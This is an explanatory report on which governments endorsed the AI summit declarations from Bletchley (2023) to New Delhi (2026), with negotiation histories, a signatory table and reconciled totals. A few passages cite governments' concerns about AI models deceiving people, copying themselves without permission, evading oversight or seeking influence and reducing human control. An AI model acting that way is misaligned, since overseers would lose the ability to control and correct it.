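# Which States Signed Which AI Summit Declarations, from Bletchley to New Delhi

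## What the AI summits are and what endorsing a declaration means

The AI summits are international meetings where governments discuss artificial intelligence with AI companies, researchers and civil society groups. The first took place at Bletchley Park, England, in November 2023, followed by summits in Seoul in May 2024, Paris in February 2025 and New Delhi in February 2026. Switzerland will host a fifth in Geneva in June 2027, according to Swissinfo's *Switzerland sets out stall for 2027 AI Summit* (2026).

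Every summit so far has produced at least one text for governments to endorse. None is a treaty, and no court can enforce them. The lists of endorsers still matter because they are among the few public records of which states accept in writing that advanced AI could cause harm on a very large scale. They are easy to misread, since a missing name may mean that a government objected or only that it had no representative there.

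### The four summits

The first meeting, the AI Safety Summit, had a narrow focus. The British government convened it to identify next steps for the safe development of "frontier AI", roughly the most capable systems of the day (UK Government, *Chair's Summary of the AI Safety Summit 2023, Bletchley Park*, 2023). On the opening day, 1 November, 28 countries and the European Union agreed to the Bletchley Declaration. The announcement by the UK Government (2023) emphasized that they included both the United States and China.

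South Korea and Britain co-chaired the Seoul summit on 21 and 22 May 2024, with safety, innovation and inclusivity as its themes. On the first day, leaders of ten countries and the EU adopted the short Seoul Declaration, with an annex on cooperation in safety science. Ministers from 27 countries and the EU adopted a longer Ministerial Statement the next day. *The Seoul Declaration by countries attending the AI Seoul Summit* (2024), from Australia's Department of Industry, Science and Resources, contains all three texts.

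France dropped "safety" from the title of its summit, the AI Action Summit, which it co-chaired with India on 10 and 11 February 2025. The summit covered public-interest AI, the future of work, innovation and culture, trust, and global governance. India then held the five-day AI Impact Summit in February 2026, the first of the series in the Global South (Nolan, 2026, *India's AI Impact Summit closes with the New Delhi Declaration*). Its programme had seven "chakras", or pillars, including skills, energy efficiency and wider access to AI resources.

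Attendance grew as the agenda widened. Bletchley had 28 governments and the EU. The French presidency's version of the Paris text, *Statement on Inclusive and Sustainable Artificial Intelligence for People and the Planet* (2025), opens with "participants from over 100 countries". These participants include companies, universities and campaign groups as well as governments, so the figure may overstate the number of governments involved. Australia's Department of Industry, Science and Resources, in *Australia signs Paris AI Action Summit statement*, put the number of countries at over 90 besides Australia.

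The summits have no charter or permanent secretariat. In *The Future of the AI Summit Series*, a policy memo written before the Paris summit, Velasco, Martinet and colleagues (2025) described the series as improvised and heavily reliant on the host country. They wanted a core group of leading AI countries to keep working on the most advanced systems, with a second track for other countries and broader topics. They feared that without some such division, the summits could get caught up in wider disputes like those over social media regulation.

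### Frontier AI and catastrophic risk

The term "frontier AI" recurs in the early texts. The first declaration, the UK Government's *The Bletchley Declaration by Countries Attending the AI Safety Summit* (2023), defines it as highly capable general-purpose models that can do a wide variety of tasks and that match or exceed "today's most advanced models", together with some specialised systems that could cause comparable harm. The definition sets no fixed level of capability, so the threshold rises as the technology improves, and a model at the frontier in November 2023 is now well below it.

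Catastrophic risk means the risk of very large-scale harm from such systems. The governments at Bletchley wrote of "serious, even catastrophic, harm, either deliberate or unintentional". They were concerned that people might misuse a model, for instance in a cyberattack or to make a biological weapon, or that a model might behave in ways its developers did not intend and could not control. The ministers at Seoul used the word "severe" and gave more specific examples, namely a model that meaningfully helps non-state groups seeking chemical or biological weapons, and one that evades human oversight by deceiving people or copying itself without permission.

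None of the texts sets a number, such as a count of deaths or a sum of damage, above which a harm is severe or catastrophic, so two governments can sign the same sentence with rather different disasters in mind. The Seoul ministers planned to work out thresholds later. Military AI is also excluded. A footnote to the Paris text limits its scope to civil uses, "in line with the approach of previous Summits".

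### How governments agree a text

The host prepares a draft, officials from other governments comment on it, and each government then decides at home whether to accept the result. Most of this happens before the summit. A working group on AI governance met for seven months before the Paris summit, with 29 states, six international organisations, seven technology companies and ten civil society organisations taking part, according to *Statement on International Artificial Intelligence Governance* by its co-chairs, Singh and Verdier. Its task was to seek common ground on which areas of AI need governing. The Paris Statement itself was negotiated through separate channels, of which the EU's is the easiest to follow.

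The European Commission, the EU's executive, cannot endorse a summit text on the Union's behalf on its own. In July 2016 the EU's Court of Justice confirmed that the Council, where the member governments sit, has a say in negotiating and agreeing non-binding texts with outside countries, known in Brussels as "non-binding instruments", or NBIs. The Council of the European Union's *Follow up to Judgment in Case C-660/13* (2017) sets out the procedure that the institutions settled for such cases in December 2017.

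For the Paris summit, the process took about eleven weeks. On 19 November 2024 the Commission told the Council that it intended to attend and to endorse the resulting non-binding statements. On 2 December the Council authorised it to negotiate. The Commission presented drafts to a working party of national officials on 14, 21 and 31 January, and the officials could reply in writing. The Commission revised the text in response and submitted a final version on 4 February. This chronology comes from the Council of the European Union's *Endorsement of the Statement on Inclusive and Sustainable Artificial intelligence* (2025).

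The governments voted by written procedure, sending their votes by message without a meeting of ministers. On 5 February the Council's secretariat asked each of them for a yes or a no by noon the next day, in the Council of the European Union's *Written procedure to approve the Statement on Inclusive and Sustainable Artificial Intelligence* (2025). It extended the deadline twice. The Council of the European Union's *End of written procedure* (2025) records that the vote closed at 19:09 on 6 February with every delegation in favour. The summit opened four days later.

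The wording still changed slightly after 27 governments had voted. The Council of the European Union's *Statement on Inclusive and Sustainable Artificial Intelligence for People and the Planet* (2025), which the secretariat circulated on 7 February, has the participants working "towards a mapping of existing areas of AI governance". The version that the Élysée released on 11 February omits that sentence, and the participants only take note of discussions in international forums.

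New Delhi followed the same pattern, with fewer late changes. By 10 February 2026, EU officials had a revised draft, the Council of the European Union's *AI Impact Summit Declaration* (2026). Three days later they had the text for endorsement, the Council of the European Union's *Declaration to be endorsed by the Commission on behalf of the Union* (2026), with the placeholders "A", "B" and "C" where the names of the endorsing countries would go. Apart from the names, the published declaration differs from that text only in spelling, grammar and minor layout details. By the time the delegations met on 19 February, the only open question was who would endorse it.

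### What a signature commits a state to

Endorsing a declaration creates no legal obligations. The texts have no ratification clause, no inspections and no penalty for a government that fails to act on them. Their political commitments vary in strength. In the Bletchley Declaration, governments "resolve" to deepen their cooperation on frontier AI and to support a research network, though they also allow that their approaches may differ with national circumstances. The New Delhi Declaration is worded much more cautiously. In the official text from India's Ministry of External Affairs (2026), the endorsers mostly "take note of" or "recognize" various initiatives, and the word "voluntary" appears ten times. In diplomatic usage, to take note of something is to acknowledge that it exists without necessarily approving of it.

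Governments still bargain over the wording. When the EU's members approved the Paris Statement, Italy added a reservation that it would decide later whether to join a planned platform for public-interest AI, because there were too few details. Italy had no obligation to join, but it evidently wanted to avoid the impression that it had agreed to. It is not among the nine founding members named in the Élysée text. The US reportedly went further and demanded that the statement leave out existential risk, AI's environmental impact and the United Nations. *What Comes After the Paris AI Summit?*, a commentary by Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh for the London security think tank RUSI, attributes this to *The Times*. The account is second-hand, but if it is accurate, the US probably thought the wording mattered.

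One reason for the trouble is that negotiators reuse old language. The leaders at Seoul built explicitly on Bletchley, and the Paris signatories commended both earlier summits. A phrase that many governments have accepted once is easier to propose again, and other governments and journalists will notice if it disappears.

The texts can also have practical effects without being legally binding. In a memo, Velasco and colleagues credit the first two summits with an international scientific report on AI safety, safety commitments from leading companies and the creation of national AI safety institutes. The Seoul ministers noted in their statement that the report's interim version had been published. It is harder to judge whether the summits led to the institutes, because organisers of earlier summits contributed to the memo and Britain or the United States might have set up an institute anyway.

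### What the lists are lists of

The official lists do not all record the same act. The Bletchley list is headed "The countries represented were", which reads as a record of attendance, but governments treated it as more than that. Australia's Department of Industry, Science and Resources published its minister's announcement under the title *Australia signs the Bletchley Declaration at AI Safety Summit*. The Seoul texts have no separate list and name the participants in the opening sentence. The later official list for Paris is headed "signatory countries", but the press version of 11 February is headed "Signatories", and its 73 numbered entries include the AI company Hugging Face, the university Sciences Po and, twice, Estonia. The New Delhi list is headed "Endorsing countries/international organizations". Below, "signatory" means any state or organisation on an official list, whatever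 the heading.

The EU complicates the count because it is listed in its own right. In the Bletchley text, "countries" can include international organisations. Poland, for example, took part in the Bletchley Declaration only through the EU, whereas France and Germany are also listed under their own names. News reports have got this wrong. RNZ's *A.I safety commitment signed by 29 countries, NZ not present at summit* (2023) counted 29 countries "as well as the EU", which counts the EU twice.

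Lists of endorsers can also grow after a summit, so any total needs a date. New Zealand joined the Bletchley Declaration on 23 October 2024, almost a year after the summit. The Indian public broadcaster reported 88 endorsers of the New Delhi declaration on 21 February 2026, the day after that summit closed, in News On AIR's *India-AI Impact Summit concludes with adoption of New Delhi Declaration* (2026). Bangladesh, Costa Rica and Guatemala had brought the total to 91 by 24 February, according to IANS's *91 countries and global organisations join New Delhi Declaration on AI Impact* (2026), and the foreign ministry's list now has 92 entries.

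### Absence, silence and refusal

A state may be missing from a list of signatories because it was not at the meeting. The host decides whom to invite, and some formats are small by design, like the leaders' session at Seoul. New Zealand is the clearest case. RNZ reported that it did not sign at Bletchley because it had no representative there. Its absence did not reflect disagreement, since it signed the Seoul Ministerial Statement six months later and then joined the Bletchley text. In the New Zealand Government's *NZ Joins UK Initiative For AI Safety*, the minister, Judith Collins, called it "an important international agreement".

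Other states attend and do not sign, usually without explaining why. Australia's Department of Industry, Science and Resources (2024) counts 28 countries, including Australia, and the EU at the Seoul summit, and 27 of those countries signed the Ministerial Statement. Over 90 countries attended the Paris summit, but the press version of the list has only 57 states, counting Estonia once although it is listed twice. Some of the others may have sent only a company or an academic, and some may have wanted more time or disliked a paragraph, but an unexplained failure to sign is weak evidence for any of these reasons.

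Open refusal is rarer and more informative, because a government that declines in public has to accept some diplomatic damage and will often give a reason. Britain refused to sign at Paris, complaining that the declaration offered too little "practical clarity on global governance" and too little on national security. The United States also refused. Commentators sometimes use the word "refuse" too loosely. RUSI's commentary says that "multiple other countries" from the Bletchley process had refused to sign by the end of the summit. Israel, the Philippines, Saudi Arabia and Türkiye had all been at Bletchley and are missing from the 11 February list of signatories. But the commentary quotes no statement from any of them, and without one, readers can't tell whether they refused or simply stayed silent.

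## The four lists of signatories side by side

Of the 28 countries at Bletchley, 17 signed a text at every later summit. The United Arab Emirates may be an eighteenth, depending on which of two official lists for Paris is right. Each of the other ten signed no text at one or more later summits, though not all at the same one.

The table lists the 28 Bletchley countries in alphabetical order, then New Zealand, Mexico and Russia. A dash means only that the country is not on the official list. The Bletchley column uses the UK government's list, and both Seoul columns use the texts republished by Australia's Department of Industry, Science and Resources. A second official list for the Ministerial Statement, in the UK government's *New commitment to deepen work on severe AI risks*, has the same names as the Australian copy. The Paris column uses a 61-country list published by the Icelandic government,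 which seems to be the later of the two versions. The New Delhi column uses the list from India's Ministry of External Affairs.

| Country | Bletchley Declaration | Seoul Declaration | Seoul Ministerial Statement | Paris Statement | New Delhi Declaration |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Australia | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Brazil | Yes | – | – | Yes | Yes |
| Canada | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
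| Chile | Yes | – | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| China | Yes | – | – | Yes | Yes |
| France | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Germany | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| India | Yes | – | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Indonesia | Yes | – | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Ireland | Yes | – | – | Yes | Yes |
| Israel | Yes | – | Yes | – | Yes |
| Italy | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Japan | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Kenya | Yes | – | Yes | Yes | Yes |
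| Netherlands | Yes | – | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Nigeria | Yes | – | Yes | Yes | – |
| Philippines | Yes | – | Yes | – | Yes |
| Rwanda | Yes | – | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Saudi Arabia | Yes | – | Yes | – | Yes |
| Singapore | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| South Korea | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Spain | Yes | – | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Switzerland | Yes | – | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Türkiye | Yes | – | Yes | – | – |
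| Ukraine | Yes | – | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| United Arab Emirates | Yes | – | Yes | 58-country list only | Yes |
| United Kingdom | Yes | Yes | Yes | – | Yes |
| United States | Yes | Yes | Yes | – | Yes |
| New Zealand | Joined October 2024 | – | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Mexico | – | – | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Russia | – | – | – | – | Yes |

The EU is on all five lists in its own right. The hosts used different naming conventions, so a search for a signatory may need to include variants of its name. Saudi Arabia is under K for "Kingdom" in the Bletchley list, and the Netherlands comes after Thailand in the Paris one, presumably because it was sorted under "the". South Korea is "Republic of Korea" in some lists and not in others.

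### The totals

| Text | Countries | Organisations | Entries in all |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bletchley Declaration | 28 (29 with New Zealand) | EU | 29 (30 with New Zealand) |
| Seoul Declaration | 10 | EU | 11 |
| Seoul Ministerial Statement | 27 | EU | 28 |
| Paris Statement | 61 | EU, African Union Commission | 63 |
| New Delhi Declaration | 90 | EU, IFAD | 92 |

Reports of the Bletchley total differ because of the EU and New Zealand. Some writers get 29 by counting the EU as a country. In *Seven recommendations for Paris AI Declaration to turn into action*, the press freedom group Reporters Without Borders gives the Paris Statement 62 signatories, 32 more than Bletchley. That leaves 30 for Bletchley, which is correct only if both the EU and New Zealand are included.

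For Seoul, "ten countries" and "27 countries" are both correct because they refer to different texts. The leaders of ten countries adopted the Seoul Declaration, and 27 countries, including those ten, signed the Ministerial Statement a day later, so the total for the summit is 27. China signed neither, although the UK government wrote that China took part in person and joined the discussions on the second day. Australia counted one more country at the summit than signed, and the extra country may well be China.

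The number of signatory countries rose from 28 at Bletchley to 61 at Paris partly because more EU members signed individually. Only six (France, Germany, Ireland, Italy, the Netherlands and Spain) signed the Bletchley Declaration under their own names, but all 27 signed at Paris. Of the 40 countries on the later Paris list that had not been at Bletchley, 21 were EU members that had already taken part through the Union. The remaining 19 are a better measure of how much participation had widened.

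### Paris: 58, 61 or 64

The French president's office, the Élysée, released the statement on 11 February 2025 with two different lists of signatories. The English version, which Digital Watch's *AI Action Summit* (2025) reproduces, lists Estonia twice and omits Cambodia. Its country entries are numbered up to 58, and another 15 entries are organisations.

The French version, the Élysée's *Déclaration sur une intelligence artificielle durable et inclusive* (2025), lists Estonia only once and adds Cambodia, so the country list still ends at number 58. Of the English version's 15 other entries, it keeps only the EU and the African Union Commission, for a total of 60. The English version had listed the EU as "European Commission (and the 27 member states)", which repeated 27 countries already on the list. An English copy from the Prime Minister of Canada (2025) has the same 60 names as the French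 text.

Journalists writing that day used these figures. The Brussels Times' *Paris Summit* (2025), for instance, reported 58 countries. But the Élysée said more countries might sign in the hours after the event, according to Deccan Herald's *US, Britain have not signed Paris AI summit declaration*.

Some evidently did. By the next morning, the Emirati state news agency, WAM, put the number at 61 in a report that Aletihad carried as *61 countries agree on 'open, inclusive, ethical' AI at summit in France* (2025). Climate Action, a climate events organiser, counted 63 signatories: 61 countries, the EU and the African Union Commission. The Icelandic government's copy has the same breakdown.

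The list gained six names (Colombia, Côte d'Ivoire, Egypt, Iceland, Liechtenstein and Moldova) and lost three (South Africa, the United Arab Emirates and the Vatican), a net increase of three. There seems to be no public explanation for the removals. The three may have withdrawn, or the Élysée may have named them before they had agreed. A clerical error is also possible, given what happened to Estonia and Cambodia.

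Among the 28 Bletchley countries, this affects only the UAE. Its name is in both versions of 11 February and in the Canadian copy, but not in the 61-country list. A report by WAM, the UAE's own news agency, names China, France and India among the signatories but not the UAE. That would be a little surprising if the UAE had signed, but the report is short, so the omission is weak evidence. The 61-country list is later and probably the better guide, because it includes the late signatures and matches the total that news reports had settled on by 12 February. If it is correct, the UAE did not sign, but this is not certain, and any statement about the UAE and Paris needs a note saying so. South Africa and the Vatican are on none of the other lists, so if the later list is correct, neither has signed any of the five texts.

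A few reports give totals that match no official list. HRD's *Over 60 signatories push for 'inclusive, open' approach to AI*, from a trade magazine for personnel managers, gives 60 signatories in its opening paragraph and 64 further down, including the Vatican. The 60 is the French version's total. The 64 could come from an interim list from before the Vatican was deleted, since 61 countries, two organisations and the Vatican make 64. It could also be a coincidence, since the two official lists combined contain 64 different countries. The figure of 62 from Reporters Without Borders may likewise come from a list between the two versions.

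Readers can also mistake countries named in the footnotes for signatories. In some copies of the Paris statement, a footnote lists the members of a different pact, including the United Kingdom, which did not sign the statement. Misreading the footnote on the founding members of the public-interest AI platform matters less, because all nine also signed.

### New Delhi: 88 to 92

The New Delhi figures are easier to reconcile because the list only grew. The total was 88 on 21 February, and IANS reported 91 on 24 February. *AI Impact Summit Declaration, New Delhi* (2026), a copy from between those dates on the website of the Embassy of India, Belgrade, has 89 entries. It includes Bangladesh but not Costa Rica or Guatemala, so Bangladesh was apparently the first of the three late signatories.

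The foreign ministry's list has 92 names, one more than the total of 91. The extra name is Colombia, which is not on the embassy's copy. No announcement of Colombia's endorsement accompanies the list, but Colombia presumably endorsed the declaration after 24 February.

All of these totals include two organisations, the EU and IFAD (the International Fund for Agricultural Development, a UN agency that finances farming projects in poor rural areas). The number of countries therefore rose from 86 to 90, and a headline figure of 88, 91 or 92 "countries" is two too high.

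### Patterns among the Bletchley countries

The sorting below uses the Ministerial Statement as the Seoul text. The Seoul Declaration came from a leaders' session for a small group, so using it would count 17 countries as non-signatories at Seoul even though their ministers signed the longer Ministerial Statement the next day.

On that basis, the 17 countries that signed at all four summits are Australia, Canada, Chile, France, Germany, India, Indonesia, Italy, Japan, Kenya, the Netherlands, Rwanda, Singapore, South Korea, Spain, Switzerland and Ukraine. The number is 18 if New Zealand's late accession to the Bletchley Declaration counts. Eight of these countries also signed the Seoul Declaration: Australia, Canada, France, Germany, Italy, Japan, Singapore and South Korea.

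China, Brazil and Ireland are on every list except Seoul's. Unlike the other two, Ireland took part at Seoul through the EU, as Poland had at Bletchley.

The United States, the United Kingdom, Saudi Arabia, Israel and the Philippines signed every declaration except the one from Paris. The same is true of the UAE if the 61-country list is right. If the list of 11 February is right instead, the UAE signed all four, which raises the number of states that did so to 18, or 19 with New Zealand.

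Nigeria is missing only from the New Delhi list. Türkiye is missing from both the Paris and New Delhi lists, and is the only one of the 28 missing from more than one. Its most recent signature is from May 2024.

Of the original 28 signatories, 25 signed the Ministerial Statement, 21 the Paris Statement (22 with the UAE) and 26 the New Delhi Declaration. Nigeria and Türkiye were the only two missing from the New Delhi Declaration.

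### Countries that were not at Bletchley

Mexico and New Zealand are the only countries that did not sign at Bletchley but signed at all three later summits. Of the 90 countries that signed the New Delhi Declaration, 30 had signed none of the earlier texts. They include Russia, Iran, Cuba, Ethiopia, Peru and Uzbekistan.

Only seven countries on the later Paris list did not endorse the New Delhi text: Côte d'Ivoire, Djibouti, Moldova, Monaco, Nigeria, Thailand and Uruguay. The other 54 signed both.

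Across the series, 98 countries have signed at least one text, or 100 if South Africa and the Vatican are included, which appear only on the Paris lists of 11 February.

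## Bletchley, November 2023: China and the United States sign the same warning

Little of the Bletchley Declaration is about catastrophe. Its first two paragraphs describe AI's benefits for health, education, clean energy and the UN's development goals. The third covers bias, privacy, deceptive content and other harms that were already familiar in 2023, all of which the signatories call "critically important". The fourth paragraph contains the warning that made the declaration famous.

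### The risk paragraph

At Bletchley, the governments named misuse and loss of control as the main dangers. The text on the UK Government's website describes loss of control as "unintended issues of control relating to alignment with human intent". Researchers use "alignment" to mean making an AI system pursue the goals people want it to.

The signatories also said they were worried because nobody fully understands the models' capabilities, which makes them hard to predict. They were "especially concerned" about cybersecurity and biotechnology, and they added disinformation as a risk that frontier AI might amplify. They gave no examples. Sunak's (2023) *Prime Minister's speech on AI*, given six days before the summit, had mentioned terrorist groups and chemical and biological weapons, but the declaration mentions neither terrorists nor weapons.

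The description of the risks ends with a sentence on the "potential" for "serious, even catastrophic, harm", which gives no probability or date. The governments call it "especially urgent" to deepen understanding of the risks and of possible responses, a goal much easier to agree on than the responses themselves.

An earlier draft, dated 16 October and sent to participants, was blunter, and several of its phrases were cut in the two weeks before the summit. *U.K. Prime Minister Rishi Sunak pushes countries to label AI as capable* (Milligan and Deutsch, 2023) quoted from that draft.

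| Draft, 16 October | Final text, 1 November |
|---|---|
| AI "must be" safe and human-centric | AI "should be" safe and human-centric |
| "significant, even catastrophic, harm" | "serious, even catastrophic, harm" |
| harm from "the most dangerous capabilities" | harm from "the most significant capabilities" |
| AI systems "may seek to increase their own influence and reduce human control" | "unintended issues of control relating to alignment with human intent" |
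| "potentially dangerous" capabilities | "potentially harmful" systems |

The final text kept "catastrophic", although a sceptical government would probably have tried hardest to remove that word. The biggest change concerns control. The draft described AI systems that might try to gain influence at people's expense, whereas the final wording would also fit a much more ordinary failure, such as a model that misinterprets its instructions. It is not clear who asked for the change. The UK government's announcement that day, *Countries agree to safe and responsible development of frontier AI* (2023), still has "potentially dangerous" in its summary, presumably because someone worked from the older draft.

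The declaration also does not mention extinction. Sunak had quoted a statement by hundreds of AI experts that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority, but added that some experts think the worst will never happen. A reader commenting on *The Bletchley Declaration on AI Safety*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, pointed out that the governments had not mentioned an AI takeover. The reader still graded the wording "maybe B+", slightly better than expected.

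### Shared evidence, separate policies

The first part of the signatories' agenda was to identify the risks that concern all of them and build a common scientific understanding of those risks. The second was to develop "respective risk-based policies across our countries", along with more transparency from companies, better evaluation metrics, tools for safety testing and more expertise inside government. They also resolved to support an international network of research on frontier AI safety. A separate agreement the next day led to what is now the International AI Safety Report.

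The word "respective" means that each country writes its own policy. The governments added that their approaches "may differ based on national circumstances and applicable legal frameworks". The declaration uses "as appropriate" or "where appropriate" five times. In one passage the governments resolve to "identify, understand and as appropriate act", which makes only the action optional.

This let the EU and Britain sign without changing their very different plans for regulating AI. The EU wanted any common approach to fit its own AI legislation, as Milligan and Deutsch reported, while Sunak had just told his audience that Britain's answer was "not to rush to regulate".

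The Bletchley Declaration is a little firmer on companies. It gives developers of the most powerful systems "a particularly strong responsibility" for ensuring safety, including through testing and evaluations. But the governments only "encourage" them to be open about how they plan to measure and reduce harmful capabilities, and the openness need only be "context-appropriate".

British ministers announced that the countries had agreed on the urgent need to "understand and collectively manage" the risks, but the declaration contains no commitment to collective management.

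Participants at the summit discussed tougher measures, according to the chair's summary from the UK Government. Several thought that voluntary commitments would eventually need a legal basis. Others suggested that developers should have to prove a model safe before deploying it, that governments should test models early in training, or that AI in critical infrastructure should have an infallible off-switch. None of these ideas is in the declaration, but the participants agreed to return to them at the summits in South Korea and France.

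### The invitation to Beijing

Britain invited China when relations between the two countries were poor. Police had recently arrested a parliamentary researcher under the Official Secrets Act, one of the security disputes The Independent mentioned in its report on the invitation. Chatham House's *Balancing China's role in the UK's AI agenda* (2023) cites Britain's earlier decision to bar the Chinese company Huawei from its 5G network, and its accusation, made with allies, that Chinese state-backed hackers carried out the Microsoft Exchange attacks of 2021.

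The loudest objections came from Sunak's own party. *Liz Truss ‘deeply disturbed’ by Sunak’s invitation to China* (Forrest and Devlin, 2023) reported that Truss, Sunak's predecessor as prime minister, wanted the invitation withdrawn. She argued that Beijing sees AI as a means of state control and that "no reasonable person" would expect it to keep to anything agreed at such a summit. Iain Duncan Smith, a former party leader, thought that engaging with China "only makes us look weak". But Bob Seely, a Conservative MP who had pushed for a tougher policy on China, called the invitation "broadly good news", though he saw a risk that China would "see what everyone is up to, and then do their own thing".

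Sunak answered that there could be "no serious strategy for AI" without at least trying to engage all the leading AI powers. In an interview quoted in NBC DFW's *China says it will back global consensus on AI* (2023), Michelle Donelan, the technology secretary, compared AI to climate change, where countries that act alone achieve little. Their argument held even if China was untrustworthy, because Chinese companies might build dangerous systems and an agreement without Beijing would leave a large gap.

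Six days before the summit opened, Sunak still could not say with complete certainty that the Chinese would come. Wu Zhaohui, a vice minister of science and technology, led the Chinese delegation, spoke at the opening session and shared the stage with the US commerce secretary, Gina Raimondo. The Chinese Academy of Sciences, Alibaba, Tencent and Concordia AI, a Chinese AI safety organisation, also sent people. Concordia AI's newsletter *AI Safety in China #4* describes the visit.

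Wu called for better management of technological risks, continued human control of AI and a stronger voice for developing countries. Wu said China was willing to "enhance dialogue and communication in AI safety with all sides". More pointedly, Wu defended the open release of AI models and said that all nations have the right to develop and use the technology. In an interview for *Why China’s Involvement in the U.K. AI Safety Summit Was So Significant* (Henshall, 2023), Bill Drexel of the Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank, took this as a reference to American limits on chip exports.

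### What China had proposed two weeks earlier

Most of Wu's points came from the Global AI Governance Initiative, which President Xi Jinping had announced on 18 October 2023 at a forum in Beijing on the Belt and Road, China's overseas infrastructure programme. The Chinese delegation promoted the initiative at Bletchley, according to Xinhua's *China calls for AI safety cooperation at summit* (2023).

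The *Global AI Governance Initiative* (China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs, 2023) overlaps with the Bletchley Declaration more than one might expect. It calls for developers to "ensure that AI always remains under human control" and for a testing system based on levels of risk. China wanted countries to work together against misuse by terrorists and organised criminals, which is more specific than anything in the declaration. It also wanted "full respect for differences in policies and practices among countries", which the Bletchley clause on national circumstances roughly provided.

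The Chinese document describes the scale of the danger in milder terms, as "unpredictable risks and complicated challenges", and does not mention catastrophe. At Bletchley, China accepted stronger language about harm than it had chosen two weeks before.

China also had demands that the declaration leaves out. It opposed "exclusive groups" that obstruct other countries' AI development, and "unilateral coercive measures" that disrupt the supply chain. The second complaint almost certainly concerns American export controls, which Washington had tightened again on 17 October, the day before Xi's announcement. China also supported UN discussions on an international institution to govern AI, but the Bletchley signatories promised only to work through "existing international fora and other relevant initiatives". China signed anyway, so it evidently did not treat any of these demands as a condition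 of signing.

### The second day

The first day was devoted to the declaration. Sunak brought together a smaller group on the second day, which the British government described as "like-minded". The National's *Rishi Sunak to lead talks at first AI Safety Summit* (2023) listed the US, the EU, Italy, France, Germany, Australia and the UN, with Japan, South Korea and Singapore joining by video. Ministers also held roundtables that day, including one led by Donelan where they discussed the planned scientific report and the danger of deepfakes in elections, according to the UK government's *AI Safety Summit 2023* (2023).

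The leaders' session produced a separate statement, the UK government's *Safety Testing* (2023). Ten countries joined it: Australia, Canada, France, Germany, Italy, Japan, Singapore, South Korea, the United Kingdom and the United States. The EU also joined, along with ten companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta and the French developer Mistral AI.

This statement is much more practical than the declaration. The governments accepted a growing role in seeing that outside evaluators test frontier models from their own countries, before and after deployment, for dangers to national security and public safety. They planned to pay for public testing capacity, exchange staff, share results where they safely could and work towards common standards. Like the declaration, the statement has many hedges ("depending on their circumstances", "as appropriate"), but it does describe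 work that officials would do. They would do it with other governments that had "aligned interests", a phrase that seems unlikely to include China.

It was briefly unclear whether China had attended the summit's second day. It was missing from the list of participants and the group photograph, and a journalist asked Sunak at the closing press conference why he had excluded it. The next day the Chinese science ministry announced that Wu had attended a ministerial meeting on the second day, as Reuters' *China took part in leaders' AI meeting* (2023) reported. *Rival powers agree that AI poses new risks* (2023) places Wu in the leaders' closed meetings. He seems more likely to have attended one of the ministers' roundtables, because China's invitation covered only the ministerial meeting, according to *The AI Seoul Summit*, an analysis by the Washington think tank CSIS.

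China may not have refused to join the testing statement. The ministry declined to tell Reuters why China had not agreed to it, and Britain would not comment on individual countries. Oliver Dowden, the deputy prime minister, had said beforehand that some sessions were for like-minded countries and "it might not be appropriate for China to join". Protocol may also have mattered, since Wu was junior to the other participants. Of the 28 Bletchley countries, 18 are missing from the testing statement, including India, Brazil, Switzerland and Spain. China's absence is therefore better evidence of how Britain arranged the day than of any Chinese objection to testing, which China had itself called for in October.

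The smaller group lasted. It was the same ten countries and the EU that adopted the Seoul Declaration in May 2024, again without China.

### Why everyone who came could sign

The British government chose which countries to invite. By 7 September it had invited only six of the EU's 27 members, as UKTN (2023) noted, and the same six later appeared on the list of signatories under their own names. New Zealand, the only late signatory, had been on a guest list that the Press Association published in LBC's *Who is and is not coming to the AI Safety Summit?*. No government is known to have attended and refused to sign, but most of the world's governments did not attend.

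Few countries were invited, but in UK Parliament's *Update on the AI Safety Summit* (2023), a minister claimed that the signatories covered a majority of the world's population and economy. This is plausible, since they included China, India, the US and the EU. But Lehuedé, a Cambridge researcher writing in the week of the summit, argued that Sunak's supposedly global event would appeal to a narrow set of countries, while China was already talking to developing and non-Western governments about AI.

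The declaration also required very little of its signatories. It set no threshold of computing power or capability, so no government had to concede that a particular model, its own or a rival's, was dangerous. Like the later summit texts, it created no legal duties, and the closest it came to a deadline was the hope of "meeting again in 2024". Britain had wanted the wording settled by 25 October, a week before the summit, so governments had time to remove phrases they disliked without public embarrassment.

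The declaration also mentions the "digital divide" and welcomes policies that could help developing countries build their AI capacity. Alongside it, Britain, Canada, the US, the Gates Foundation and others announced an £80 million programme to work with innovators and institutions across Africa. Governments with no frontier developers to regulate, such as Kenya's and Rwanda's, gave up nothing by endorsing the warning, and the rest of the text was mildly useful to them.

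The Bletchley Declaration contains language to suit almost every government. It includes "pro-innovation" for those wary of regulation and "risk-based" for those drafting it, and it mentions both human rights and national circumstances. This is common in diplomatic texts, and it makes the signatures hard to interpret because two governments may have signed for the sake of different sentences.

### A common minimum, or words that cost nothing

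Sunak told reporters that some had said "we shouldn't even invite China" and others had said there would never be an agreement. "Both were wrong," he said. Concordia AI saw the signature as a sign that China wanted to engage globally on AI. Jeffrey Ding, who studies Chinese technology at George Washington University, told Henshall that it was "so important" to have China there because it was one of the two main developers of frontier models.

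Robert Trager of the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative argued that rivals can cooperate on a narrow common interest without improving their overall relations. Trager's example was the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty of 1968, which the US and the Soviet Union both backed during the Cold War. On this view, the export controls and technology disputes do not make the Bletchley text meaningless. The comparison is limited because, unlike the Bletchley text, the treaty bound its members and came with inspections.

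Drexel disagreed with most of this, telling Henshall that "you really miss the forest for the trees" if you think the two countries were coming together on AI when Washington had declared "something close to economic war" on China's AI industry. American diplomats complain that whenever they try to handle a shared problem such as climate or space debris separately, Beijing subordinates it to its wider contest with the US. Drexel also suggested that talking about safety might buy China time to catch up. The declaration contains few promises that China could break, which weakens Truss's objection that China would not keep its word.

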